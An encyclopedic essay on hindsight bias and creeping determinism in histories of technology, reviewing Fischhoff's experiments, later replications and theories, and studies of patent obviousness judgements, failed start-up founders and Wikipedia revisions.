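# Hindsight bias and creeping determinism in histories of technology

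## What hindsight bias and creeping determinism are

Hindsight bias is the way knowing an event's outcome changes people's judgements of what was likely, foreseeable or predicted beforehand. Psychologists have measured it since the 1970s in settings including elections, medical diagnosis, court cases and sport. Creeping determinism is the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's name for a closely related tendency to see a reported outcome as having been relatively inevitable, without noticing that the report has changed one's view. Both are relevant to histories of technology, whose authors nearly always know which inventions succeeded before they start writing.

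In July 1958, for example, the US Office of Naval Research held a press conference in Washington to present the perceptron, a system by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt that learned to recognise simple patterns. *The machine that learned too early* (2026), an online history of the perceptron, quotes a New York Times report that the Navy expected it to grow into a computer able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". By the late 1960s the field had turned against neural networks, the family of systems to which the perceptron belongs, and the official view was that researchers had to abandon them. Writing in *Social Studies of Science*, Mikel Olazaran attributes that view to the growing authority of a rival school, symbolic AI, and adds that the revival of neural networks in the late 1980s led to a rewriting of the official history.

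How readers interpret the words in the Times depends on what has happened since. A reader in 1975 would have seen naval hype about a machine that came to nothing, but a reader in 2026, when neural networks underlie the leading AI systems, can see a forecast made some decades too soon. The 2026 history contains both readings, since it puts the press conference under the heading "The Hype" while its title presents a machine ahead of its time. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* places the perceptron in a period that nobody living through it could have known was early. Knowing what came next also makes it hard to judge what a careful reader could have concluded in July 1958 from a demonstration of simple pattern recognition.

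### Outcome knowledge and foresight

Fischhoff set out the basic terms in a 1975 paper, *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted in 2003). Outcome knowledge means knowing how an event turned out when judging the situation before it. A foresight judgement is a probability or assessment that somebody gives without that knowledge, even if the event is long past. For example, a student who reads about a nineteenth-century war in Nepal without knowing who won can make a foresight judgement about it. *Hindsight*, Fischhoff's 1974 research report for the US Navy, treated such a student as being in much the same position as an observer at the time. The comparison is imperfect, since the observer would have had far more information than a short passage provides. But it makes experiments possible, because researchers can't make people forget an outcome and so need participants who never learned it.

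The size of the bias is the estimate people give with outcome knowledge minus the estimate they give in foresight. Roese and Vohs (2012), in their research review *Hindsight Bias*, give the example of a voter who in August 2008 put Barack Obama's chance of winning the US presidency at about 60 per cent. After the election, the same voter concludes that the chance in August must have been at least 80 per cent. The bias is 20 percentage points or more. Nobody knows what Obama's chances really were, but measuring the bias requires only the voter's two estimates.

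People do learn from outcomes, so it remains unclear how much of this shift should be called bias. For Roese and Vohs, that depends on how the knowledge is used. A doctor who sees a tumour on a recent X-ray should use that image to plan treatment. If the same doctor testifies that a colleague ought to have seen the tumour on an earlier image, which looks clean to the unaided eye, the later image has influenced a judgement about a time when it did not exist. Other psychologists emphasise awareness. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in their own *Hindsight Bias*, note that people's apparent failure to notice the change in their judgements originally justified the word "bias". In a retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff still says that the bias arises when people do not realise how far observing an event has changed their perception of the world.

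### Where the phrase "creeping determinism" comes from

Fischhoff got the idea as a graduate student from an article in which the psychologist Paul Meehl described clinicians' exaggerated feeling of having known all along how their cases would end. According to Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias*, he immediately connected this feeling with the way people talk about political events. In the 1975 paper, he supported the idea by quoting the theologian and historian Georges Florovsky: "The tendency toward determinism is somehow implied in the method of retrospection itself." Florovsky wrote that when we look back, we seem to perceive a logic in events and get the impression that nothing else could have happened. Fischhoff suggested "creeping determinism" as a name for this tendency.

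Florovsky's 1959 essay "The Predicament of the Christian Historian", reprinted in his collection *Christianity and Culture*, continues past the lines Fischhoff quotes. Florovsky goes on to say that historians' rational schemes conceal the contingency of events (how much an outcome would have differed if earlier events had gone slightly differently), and that historians sometimes remove it on purpose. He still wants them to view events in retrospect. He argues that nobody can picture the Athens of Pericles except against the later collapse of Athenian democracy, and that a writer who managed to become a mere contemporary of the events would no longer be writing history. By that standard, a history of the perceptron that left out the later fate of neural networks would be a poor one. The danger Florovsky sees is that historians will mistake the order they find in hindsight for an order the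 events had at the time.

Fischhoff turned this remark about historians into a hypothesis about anyone who learns how something ended. He distinguished creeping determinism from philosophical determinism, the conscious belief that whatever happens has to happen. In his 1974 report, he calls the two essentially independent and illustrates the difference with a local scandal. That spring Carl Bowles, a convicted murderer who had been a model prisoner, left the Oregon State Penitentiary on an overnight pass and absconded. A philosophical determinist believes the escape was inevitable but may still be astonished by it and deny that anyone could have foreseen it. A creeping determinist may never have heard of the debate about free will, but on learning of the escape he feels that it was more or less bound to happen.

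By definition, creeping determinism makes an outcome seem more or less inevitable, not certain. In Fischhoff's first experiment, telling people an outcome roughly doubled its perceived odds, but hardly anyone put it at 100 per cent. A historian can therefore sincerely reject the idea that technology follows a fixed path and still rate the path it took as more likely than anyone had reason to think beforehand.

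### How psychologists test for it

Most experiments use one of two designs. In the hypothetical design, different people judge the same situation with and without the outcome. The classic example is Fischhoff's passage of about 150 words on the war between the British and the Gurkhas that began in 1814. It had four possible results: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying which result had occurred, and each group was given a different one. Everyone then divided 100 per cent among the four results. The bias is the difference between the probability people assign to a result when they believe it happened and the probability the uninformed group assigns to it.

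Three of the four endings were false. If readers told of a Gurkha victory rate it as likelier than uninformed readers do, they cannot have spotted the true causes of the result in the passage, because the Gurkhas lost. In a stricter version, researchers tell the informed groups to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. This instruction is why the design is called "hypothetical".

In the memory design, people make a forecast and later try to recall it. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth used it to study forecasts about President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Before the trips, their subjects estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to remember their estimates. The design also works for factual questions. In an example from Bernstein and colleagues, a woman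 guesses that a piano has 50 keys, learns that it has 88, and then recalls having guessed 80, which is 30 keys closer to the right answer than her actual guess. Because people forget their guesses anyway, researchers add control questions whose answers they never reveal. Recall errors on those questions go in both directions, so researchers count only a shift towards the revealed answer as hindsight bias.

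Each design has a limitation that matters for history. The memory design has a firm benchmark in the recorded forecast, but someone must have asked for that forecast before the outcome was known. It can't be used to test a historian born after 1958 on the perceptron, because that historian made no forecast to recall. The hypothetical design works for events of any age, but when it compares separate groups, it measures only the average difference between them, not how far any one reader has shifted.

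### Three components

For a long time researchers treated the two designs as two ways of measuring the same thing. Blank, Nestler and colleagues (2008) argued in *How many hindsight biases are there?* that there are three separate biases. Memory distortion is misremembering one's own forecast. Foreseeability is the impression that one could have known the outcome. Inevitability, which they call necessity, is the impression that the outcome had to happen. Roese and Vohs illustrate the three with the sentences "I said it would happen", "I knew it would happen" and "It had to happen". Measuring memory distortion requires a recorded forecast, whereas researchers measure the other two by asking how far people agree with statements such as "Under the given circumstances, no different outcome was possible".

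The components of hindsight bias can occur separately, so a person may see an outcome as inevitable but not as foreseeable. In *Perceiving events as both inevitable and unforeseeable in hindsight*, Blank and Nestler (2006) surveyed 101 people over the internet about Leipzig's failed bid to host the Olympic Games. Those who had supported the bid and committed themselves to it tended to see its failure as both inevitable and unforeseeable. Blank and Nestler explain that believing the bid never had a chance softens the disappointment, while believing nobody could have known this spares supporters the charge of having backed a hopeless cause. An engineer whose product lost to a rival might well make both claims in a memoir.

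The four studies of 2008, which dealt with political elections, also separated the components. In three of them, memory distortion and foreseeability were essentially uncorrelated and sometimes moved in opposite directions. The fourth found a similar split between memory distortion and inevitability. Roese and Vohs accept the three components but arrange them in levels, with memory distortion at the bottom, inevitability above it and foreseeability at the top, so that a person who claims to have known also implies that the outcome was bound to happen. The Leipzig survey is compatible with this order, because Leipzig's supporters showed inevitability without foreseeability. The missing correlations are harder to reconcile with it, and Roese and Vohs themselves call the evidence for their levels sparse. Showing that a historian misjudges how foreseeable an invention was therefore does not prove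 that he also thinks it was inevitable.

### Outcome bias and the curse of knowledge

Outcome bias is judging the quality of a decision by its result. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, distinguish it from hindsight bias with the example of a risky operation in which the patient dies. Hindsight bias makes the death seem more foreseeable than it was, while outcome bias makes the surgeon look worse. In their survey of 282 people in Britain and Germany, opinions of the decision to give London the 2012 Games varied with how well people thought the Games had gone and, separately, with how foreseeable a good result seemed to them. These are correlations, but they suggest that a historian could correct for one bias and still be subject to the other.

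The curse of knowledge is the broader difficulty of setting aside what one knows when reasoning from the perspective of someone who does not know it. It affects teachers as much as historians, and it need not involve an outcome. Bernstein and colleagues list both outcome bias and the curse of knowledge among the "aliases" of hindsight bias. The three are related, but grouping them this way obscures the difference between judging how likely an outcome was and judging whether a decision was good.

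### Four forms in histories of technology

The most common form of hindsight bias in histories of technology is probably the claim that the outcome was inevitable. This is the inevitability component in narrative form, and it depends a good deal on what the historian chooses to include. Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney, who complained that historians make an existing order look inevitable by emphasizing the victorious forces and pushing the defeated ones out of sight. Rival designs that once had funding and advocates get only a paragraph, or no mention at all. The same habit contributes to Whig history, which presents the past as progress towards the present.

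Writers can also give a founder's early memo or prototype a purpose it never had, so that the result seems planned from the start. Knowing the outcome affects what they believe other people knew. Fischhoff tested something close to this when he asked students who had been told an outcome to guess the answers of students who hadn't, and they credited the uninformed students with too much foresight. Florovsky had warned of a related mistake, the "wrong ancestries" that historians construct when they mistake a resemblance between an early idea and a later one for a causal link.

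People who recount a technology's success tend to say that the losers should have seen it coming. Such accounts usually combine foreseeability, which makes the rival's success look predictable, with outcome bias, which makes the decision not to pursue the technology look stupid because it ended badly. Fischhoff wrote that misfortune appears as "incompetence, folly, or worse" to a second-guesser who knows the ending. That charge may be deserved in a given case, but the bad ending alone cannot establish it.

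Hindsight changes how warnings look more than anything else, and it can do so in either direction. If the harm came, the warning looks obvious. In her study of the attack on Pearl Harbor, Roberta Wohlstetter observed that a signal is always crystal clear after the event but obscure and open to conflicting readings before it. If the harm did not come, the warning looks silly, even if people prevented the harm by heeding it. Memory may add to this. People who had estimated the probabilities of events on Nixon's trips later recalled giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not, so someone who feared a disaster that never came may sincerely remember having been less afraid.

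## The experiments and the explanations of the effect

The passage on the Gurkha war, which Fischhoff took from E. L. Woodward's history *The Age of Reform*, gives readers reasons to expect either side to win. It describes how Hastings, the British governor-general of India, set out to end Gurkha raids from Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they fought bravely on ground that suited them. The British commanders had learned to fight on the plains, where enemies ran from a determined attack. In the mountains they struggled even to find the enemy, their troops suffered from heat and cold, and only one commander avoided minor defeats.

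### How the endings changed the estimates

Five groups of 20 students at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem read the passage in English, and four of the groups read a version with an ending. The table gives the average probability for each result.

| Result of the war | Students told no ending | Students told this result had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
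| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran the same design five more times. A class of Hebrew-speaking students in Beer Sheba read about the same war and about a psychotherapy patient. Two classes in Jerusalem read about a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and one of them also read about a second patient. Each of the six experiments had four possible endings, which gave 24 comparisons. Reporting an ending made it look more likely in all of them, by an average of 10.8 percentage points, and 22 of the differences were statistically significant individually.

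The increases ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 points. The British victory produced the largest, so it is a poor guide to the typical effect. Fischhoff printed averages for only four of the six experiments, which showed an average increase of about 13.5 points for the reported results. The two he left out must therefore have averaged only about 5. Slightly over 70 per cent of the students who knew an ending rated it as more likely than the uninformed group did on average.

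The students also rated, on a seven-point scale, how much each statement in the passage had mattered to the result. Among the Hebrew-speaking students, the statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" averaged 4.28 for those given no ending, 5.78 for those told the British had won and 4.11 for those told the Gurkhas had won. Learning from defeats helps to explain a British victory but does little to explain a British loss. The statement that the campaign "was not glorious" showed the opposite pattern, averaging 5.89 with a Gurkha victory and 4.61 with a British one. This result probably matters more to historians than the shift in probabilities, because they seldom put a percentage on anything but constantly decide which facts belong in the story.

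### When people try to set the ending aside

In his second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an ending for each of the four cases and asked them to ignore it. They still rated the reported endings 9.2 percentage points more likely than the uninformed groups did. This gap was slightly smaller than the earlier 10.8 points, but chance could account for the difference. The relevance ratings showed the same effect. Students told to disregard a British victory believed they would have noticed the importance of those sharp reverses without knowing the outcome.

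The experiment has two weaknesses. Fischhoff reused the uninformed answers from his first experiment instead of recruiting a new group, and the Gurkha passage, his best-known example, showed almost no effect. Students who were told of a British victory and asked to ignore it gave it a probability of 29.8 per cent, against 29.4 per cent from the 17 students who had never heard an ending. For two of the other three endings, the informed students gave slightly lower probabilities than the uninformed group. The average shift across the four endings was about one percentage point. Fischhoff saw no reason for this other than sampling error, and his third experiment supports him, because the same passage produced a shift of almost nine points.

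That third experiment asked 94 students to guess how students at other universities, who did not know the endings, had answered. Those who knew an ending overestimated, by 8.7 points on average, the probability that the others had assigned to it. Those who knew no ending guessed quite well, which suggests that people can put themselves in the position of an uninformed reader as long as they are uninformed too.

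### Forecasts of Nixon's trips

In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) reported students' forecasts for 15 possible outcomes of each Nixon trip. The students were not warned that they would later have to recall their answers.

About three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. For events they believed had not happened, only 57 per cent tended to remember lower probabilities, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Delay seemed to increase the bias for events that had happened, from 67 per cent of students after two weeks to 84 per cent after three to six months, though the difference is only borderline significant. The instructions let students who had forgotten a forecast give the one they would have made, so the study measures a mixture of faulty memory and guesswork.

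The students later believed that 10 per cent of the events they had called impossible in their real forecasts had happened. But hardly any of the events they remembered giving less than a 30 per cent chance had happened, so these surprises had largely disappeared from their recollections. Fischhoff and Beyth worried that people who remember their forecasts this way will see little reason to improve their methods.

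In *Hindsight bias redefined*, Fessel, Epstude and Roese (2009) found that participants were well aware afterwards that their earlier judgements had been uncertain, but were mistaken about timing. Blank, Musch and Pohl describe similar results from experiments with blurred pictures that slowly sharpen. People who know what a picture shows believe they could have recognised it much earlier than they or others actually did. A historian who admits that nobody was sure about a new technology could make a similar mistake about when its promise became visible.

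### Results of scientific experiments

Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), in *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, used scientific findings in place of political events. All participants read how certain experiments worked. Some also learned the results, while others considered the same results only as possibilities. Those who knew the results found them less surprising and thought a repeat of the experiment was more likely to produce them, according to the summary in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023). The effect shrank but did not disappear when participants had to explain how the opposite result could have occurred.

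Munnich and colleagues found a much weaker effect when they tried something similar with 112 online workers and 166 psychology students. Their materials included a study of television and delayed speech in children. Among the online workers, those who had not been told the results were the most surprised by all four findings, but the difference was clear for only one. The students showed no reliable difference in surprise. Munnich and colleagues suspect that they accidentally removed the bias by making every participant explain an alternative result before giving any ratings. The uninformed participants also had to explain first why the actual result might occur, which may have contributed because doing so could have made that result seem more plausible to them.

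### How large the effect is

Two reviews pooled the research up to the early 2000s. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it likelier, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and reported a d of 0.39, where d is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.39 means that about 65 per cent of people who know the outcome will give a higher estimate than the average person who does not. The two results are close, because a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a d of about 0.35 when the groups are of equal size.

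A small average shift can still matter to people close to a decision. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated that the bias might lead from 0 to 27 per cent of people to decide differently, depending on the conditions. It affected people familiar with a task differently from people new to it.

Both reviews found unusually large effects for "almanac" questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. Guilbault and colleagues report smaller effects for real events and case histories, which are closer to what historians work with. Only 12 of their 95 studies were unpublished, so the average may also be somewhat too high if researchers tended not to publish weak or null results.

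### Two replications that disagree

Recent attempts to repeat the 1975 work have produced conflicting results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment, in which he told participants to ignore the ending. With 890 people, they found a d of 0.60, well above the average in the reviews. They also repeated the work on scientific results with 608 people and found a d of 0.40.

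Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study of Fischhoff (1975)*, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 431 people in Brazil after registering their plan. They found no significant difference between the people who knew an ending and those who did not. When they pooled all their comparisons in an exploratory analysis, the effect size was d = 0.12. The printed interval, 0.07 to 0.37, is oddly lopsided around that figure and may contain a misprint, so it is unclear whether the data rule out an effect of zero. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists another failed replication, by Pinto in 2024. That study also dealt with depressive symptoms, and its result is worded almost identically, so it may not be independent evidence.

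Sample size explains part of the disagreement. If Seda and colleagues divided their participants evenly among Fischhoff's five conditions, each condition had about 86 people. A comparison between groups of that size would miss a true effect of 0.39 about a quarter of the time. But even the top of Seda and colleagues' interval, 0.37, is far below the 0.60 that Chen and colleagues found, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the two studies.

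A replication that uses the Gurkha war passage may well find no effect, because that passage produced almost no shift in the original version of this experiment. Some readers may also treat the instruction to answer as if they did not know the ending as a challenge, and overcorrect. A reader who skims past the final sentence won't be influenced by the ending. The language of the materials is a less convincing explanation for a null result, since Fischhoff found the effect in both Hebrew and English, and Roese and Vohs cite evidence of the bias from around the world. Neutral endings can't explain it either, because Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones.

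The Brazilian result is a good reason not to expect 24 increases out of 24 whenever a short passage includes its ending. Studies with other materials and memory experiments still provide evidence for the effect. For now, the reviews' average is a safer rough estimate of its size than either replication alone.

### Assimilation and anchoring

Blank, Musch and Pohl concluded in 2007 that no single theory could explain everything researchers had found, probably because several processes produce the bias. Some proposed explanations concern how people remember an earlier answer, while others concern how they judge an event they never had an opinion about.

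Fischhoff favoured assimilation, the idea that people immediately fit the outcome into what they already know, adjusting the meaning of the other facts until everything forms a coherent whole. When they are later asked how likely the outcome was, they rely on knowledge that the outcome has already altered. This would explain why the ratings of relevance changed and why telling people to ignore the ending helped so little. Researchers can also test this explanation with memory experiments. In a study by Linda Carli that Roese and Vohs describe, people read about a romantic encounter, which for some of them ended in a rape. A week later, those who had read that ending misremembered earlier details in ways that fitted it.

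Anchoring is a simpler explanation, in which people start from a prominent number and adjust away from it, but not far enough. Someone who hears that the British won might start at 100 per cent and work downwards. Fischhoff and Beyth used anchoring to explain the Nixon results, suggesting that students started from what they now believed and moved only part of the way back to what they had believed before. Anchoring on a number can explain why a probability is too high, but it explains the ratings of relevance less well, because hearing of a British victory supplies no number for the importance of the officers' caution.

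Researchers have tried to separate the anchoring and knowledge-updating explanations by withholding the correct answer. Suppose someone guesses the population of Lyon and then learns the populations of several other French cities, but not of Lyon. If hindsight bias comes from anchoring on the right answer, their memory of the guess should not change. If it comes from updated knowledge, the memory should shift, because any relevant feedback that updates knowledge ought to produce the bias (Kreis, 2021). Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating*, report that an earlier study by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur found the bias under such conditions, and that people's estimates for new objects also improved. The other numbers could conceivably have served as anchors, but the improvement suggests that people had learned something general about the subject.

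### Models of memory

RAFT ("reconstruction after feedback with take the best"), a model by Hoffrage, Hertwig and Gigerenzer, is also based on knowledge updating. Take the Best is a rule for choosing between two options by checking one clue at a time, starting with the most reliable, and stopping at the first clue that separates them. Someone asked which of two foreign cities is larger might check whether either is a capital, then whether either has a major airport. Suppose neither is a capital and the person, unsure about the airports, guesses wrongly. Learning the right answer makes it seem likely that the larger city has a major airport. If the person later forgets the original choice and works it out again, the assumed airport now leads them to the correct city, and they sincerely report having chosen it the first time.

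In this model, people who fail to retrieve their original choice reconstruct it from newer knowledge. The memory of the choice itself need not have changed. If a clue shifts the wrong way between the two occasions, the model can also produce reversed hindsight bias, in which people remember an answer as further from the truth than it was. According to Hoffrage and colleagues, the model accounted for 75 per cent of the cases in which the bias or its reversal occurred. They also found that helping people to recall what they had known reduced the bias, as expected if the altered clues cause it. People with few gaps in their knowledge should be less vulnerable, which may be one reason familiarity with a task matters.

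In memory-sampling models, people build an estimate from whatever comes to mind. The best known is SARA ("selective activation and reconstructive anchoring"). In this model, learning that the Eiffel Tower is 300 metres high strengthens memories that fit a height near that. When people try to reconstruct their first estimate, those memories come to mind more easily and shift the answer towards 300. A study of investors' thoughts by Therese Louie, also described by Roese and Vohs, tested whether outcomes have this selective effect. Participants learned that a company's shares had risen or fallen, or learned nothing, and then reported their thoughts. Those who knew a result mostly reported thoughts that agreed with it.

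Louie's finding supports selective activation but does not single out SARA, because assimilation would produce the same result. Blank, Musch and Pohl treat SARA and RAFT as computational versions of the broader idea that outcome knowledge interferes with memory. Both models were built mainly for factual questions that people had already answered. The readers of the Gurkha passage had no earlier answer to forget but still showed the bias within minutes.

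### Causal explanations

More recent theories explain hindsight bias about events like the Gurkha war mainly through causal sense-making. A person who learns the outcome looks for a possible cause and links the two in a story. The more coherent the story, the more inevitable the outcome seems. Roese and Vohs report that outcomes with straightforward causes produce more hindsight bias than ambiguous ones. They connect this reasoning mainly with inevitability, and simpler memory processes with memory distortion.

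Munnich and colleagues recount an experiment by Lily Wong that directly tested the effect of explanations. Her participants read about 12 studies of teaching methods. Some saw the true findings and others saw the opposite, with or without an explanation. Adding an explanation made the findings seem more obvious. Participants could find an explained result obvious even when it was the reverse of the true finding, so the feeling of obviousness is poor evidence that an explanation is right.

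People may also reason about causes differently when they look back than when they look ahead. Roese and Vohs take this point from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. Before a harvest, a farmer can see that drought, a monsoon or locusts might ruin it, and that each could have other effects too. After a bad harvest, the farmer focuses on the one result that occurred, and a single cause begins to look sufficient. Fischhoff had compared this backward reasoning to solving a maze from the exit, which hides the places where someone starting at the entrance could have got lost.

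Imagining a different outcome does not always reduce hindsight bias. A coach who says that his tennis player would have won with harder training has imagined a different result, but he has also supplied a neat cause for her defeat. According to Roese and Vohs, this kind of thinking can increase the bias. Much also depends on how easily people can think of alternatives. Lawrence Sanna and his co-workers asked people for either two or ten thoughts about how the Gurkha war could have ended differently. Munnich and colleagues report that those asked for two rated the alternative ending as more likely, while those asked for ten rated it as less likely. People seem to take the difficulty of finding ten thoughts as a sign that the alternative was far-fetched. In related studies, the difficulty no longer affected people's judgments when researchers encouraged them to blame it on something irrelevant,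 such as the lighting in the room.

### Surprise and reversed hindsight bias

Surprise sometimes protects people from hindsight bias, as one might expect, since anyone who was astonished has good evidence that they did not know. Blank, Musch and Pohl trace research on the role of surprise to a 1990 paper by David Mazursky and Chezy Ofir, who reported that very surprising outcomes could reverse the bias, so that people felt they could never have expected what happened. In a probability experiment, people who know the outcome would then give it a lower probability than people who do not.

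Later studies found that surprise can also increase the bias, and causal sense-making could reconcile the conflicting results. When an outcome surprises people, they look for an explanation. If they find one, the surprise fades and the outcome comes to seem predictable, perhaps more so than an outcome nobody tried to explain. If they don't, they remain surprised and can take this as evidence that they did not see the outcome coming. Roese and Vohs accept the first half of this account, writing that surprising outcomes heighten the bias only when people find a coherent explanation.

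The early experiments contain hints of both effects. In Fischhoff's first experiment, reports of unlikely endings raised the perceived odds by a larger factor than reports of likely ones. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the increase will look larger if the uninformed group happens to give an ending too low a probability. The Nixon study may contain a case of reversal. When students who had made forecasts about both trips believed an event had not happened, about 60 per cent of them tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. Fischhoff and Beyth suggested that the trips were notable for producing so little, and that students remembered being surprised when expected agreements failed to appear.

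People may also want to believe that an outcome was unforeseeable. Roese and Vohs suggest that those who had some control over a failure tend to deny that anyone could have seen it coming, since this clears them of blame. Bystanders face no blame and can take credit for their insight. After Benjamin Netanyahu lost the Israeli election of 1999, for example, his disappointed supporters showed more hindsight bias than his opponents. Such motives probably add to the effect more than they create it. Students in Jerusalem showed the bias when judging a war in Nepal 160 years earlier, in which they had no stake, and Christensen-Szalanski and Willham concluded from the pattern across their 122 studies that the main causes may be cognitive.

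## Hindsight in judgements about inventions, ventures and historical records

Fischhoff's students judged short passages about unfamiliar events, whereas a historian of technology may spend years on one invention, reading letters, patents and memoirs, many of them by people who also knew the outcome. Researchers have looked for hindsight bias in settings closer to this work: patent cases, founders' memories of failed start-ups, encyclopedia articles and diplomatic archives.

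### Obvious inventions

Under US law, an invention cannot be patented if it would have been obvious, at the time, to a person with ordinary skill in the field. Judges and jurors must therefore decide what a competent engineer could have thought of before the invention existed, even though they have already seen it. Historians face much the same problem when they write that a discovery was "in the air".

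Mandel (2006), in *Patently Non-Obvious*, reported the first experiment on hindsight bias in decisions about whether an invention was obvious. Mock jurors made this judgement either with or without knowing the inventor's solution. Mandel concluded that knowing the solution distorts patent decisions far more than anyone had expected, and more than hindsight distorts other legal judgements. Instructions that described the bias and warned jurors against it did not help. In simulated commercial lawsuits, lawyers had reduced the bias by telling jurors that the other side wanted them to be "Monday morning quarterbacks", fans who know after the game what the team should have done. According to *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?* (2006), a post on a patent law blog, researchers could not reproduce this effect in judgements of obviousness. Perhaps people find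 it easier to imagine that a failed company could have survived than to view a solved problem as if it were unsolved.

The federal courts had their own safeguard, the "suggestion" test, under which a court would call a combination of known parts obvious only if it found some earlier teaching, suggestion or motivation to combine them. In *Patently Non-Obvious II*, Mandel tried the test on mock jurors while the Supreme Court was considering it, and those who received the instruction were as biased as those who did not. In 2007 the Court rejected a rigid use of the test. Mandel preferred to split the decision where possible, so that jurors judge obviousness before they learn the solution. Historians can rarely do this, since they usually choose an invention because they know what became of it.

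Mandel's uninformed jurors are a benchmark for how much knowing the outcome changes judgements of obviousness, but not for how far those judgements are from the right answer. The legal standard refers to a skilled engineer, and a layperson who can't think of a solution may call it non-obvious when an engineer would have found it in an afternoon. In *Not So Obvious After All*, Lunney and Johnson therefore treat hindsight and hindsight bias as separate things to test for when they discuss Mandel's work.

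In a later article on real decisions by courts and patent examiners, Mandel found that people in similar positions reached different conclusions about the same case strikingly often. People with technical training were no better than those without it at taking the perspective of a person of ordinary skill, although he saw some signs that they might be slightly less prone to hindsight bias.

### Founders who gave up

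Historians often rely on the recollections of people who tried to build something and failed. Unlike Mandel's jurors, these people have a personal history with what they are judging. In *An investigation of hindsight bias in nascent venture activity*, Cassar and Craig (2009) followed 198 founders who later quit, using a US survey that had screened about 60,000 people to find those who were starting a business. Of the 198, 92 per cent had put in their own money, and 41 per cent had at some point worked on the business full-time.

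While still trying, these founders put their chance of success at 77.3 per cent on average. After quitting, they recalled an average estimate of 58.8 per cent. The drop was smaller among founders with postgraduate education. Age, experience of running a business and the length of the delay made no clear difference, though the delay was at least 11 months for everyone.

The two questions differed in the outcome and the point in time they covered. At the first interview, founders estimated the chance that the business would be operating in five years. Later they recalled what they had thought, when they first got involved, was the chance that it would ever become an operating business. Operating in five years is the harder condition, so this difference should have lowered the first figure and narrowed the gap. The difference in timing could have widened it. Founders may have grown more confident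 between getting involved and the first interview, in which case the lower recalled figure could be accurate.

Forgetting is a more serious alternative explanation. The forecasts and the recollections were barely correlated (0.15), and individual recollections were on average 30 points too high or too low. The median recollection was exactly 50 per cent, and a founder who had forgotten an estimate of 80 per cent and answered "fifty-fifty" would show a large drop even if the outcome had no influence. Data from founders who succeeded could have distinguished the two explanations, since hindsight bias should raise their recollections while forgetting should still lower them, but the survey included the question only for founders who had quit.

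Under either explanation, a historian who interviewed these founders after they quit would have thought them considerably more cautious than they were. The founders may be misled too. When asked about another start-up, 86 per cent thought they would do better. Cassar and Craig, like Fischhoff and Beyth, doubt that people with such memories will learn to forecast better. Former managers' accounts of business failure have the same problem.

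### Wikipedia articles before and after the event

Wikipedia keeps every earlier version of its articles, so researchers can compare versions of an article about a power station from before and after an accident. *I knew it all along* (von der Beck, 2018) reprints a study in which von der Beck, Aileen Oeberst and three colleagues made such comparisons for 33 events. They took three versions of each German article: the last one before the event, the first one after it, and the one online eight weeks later. Ten people rated from 1 to 5 how strongly each version suggested that the event would happen.

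Articles on elections, sports results, official and personal decisions, and scientific discoveries showed no clear change. Only the articles on six disasters suggested the outcome more strongly after the event, and only in the version from eight weeks later. The raters already knew the outcome when they judged the first version after the event, so their own hindsight can't easily explain a rise that came later. Phrases such as "it was not surprising that" were rare throughout and did not become more common. A computer count of words linked to causes, certainty and insight, such as "hence" and "always", rose across all the articles, but only from 3.15 to 3.49 per cent.

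Oeberst and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia's rules, which require reliable sources and a neutral tone, keep out much of the bias that individuals show. Their follow-up paper has a firmer title, *Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias* (2019). This offers historians of technology only limited reassurance, because scientific discoveries, the category nearest to their subject, included no more than six articles, and eight weeks is a short time for a story about a discovery's origins to form. The method also requires an article that existed before the event, and a device has no encyclopedia article before it is invented.

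The German Wikipedia article on the Fukushima nuclear power plant, which an earthquake and tsunami wrecked in March 2011, shows how a text can become slanted without becoming inaccurate. The version from eight weeks after the disaster was much more suggestive of a disaster than the version from before it, mainly because editors had added facts that were already known but that the old article had left out, such as the risks of the reactor type. Each addition could be true, well sourced and neutrally worded, so a check for accuracy would not reveal the slant. *A productive clash of perspectives?*, a study of Wikipedia editing, reports that independent nuclear experts rated the article highly for quality and correctness, but they assessed the version of 19 March, which predates the slanted one. Whether the change counts as bias is debatable, since the old article was arguably worse for leaving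 the risks out. The later version becomes misleading when a reader takes the prominence of the risks in May as evidence of how prominent they were in February.

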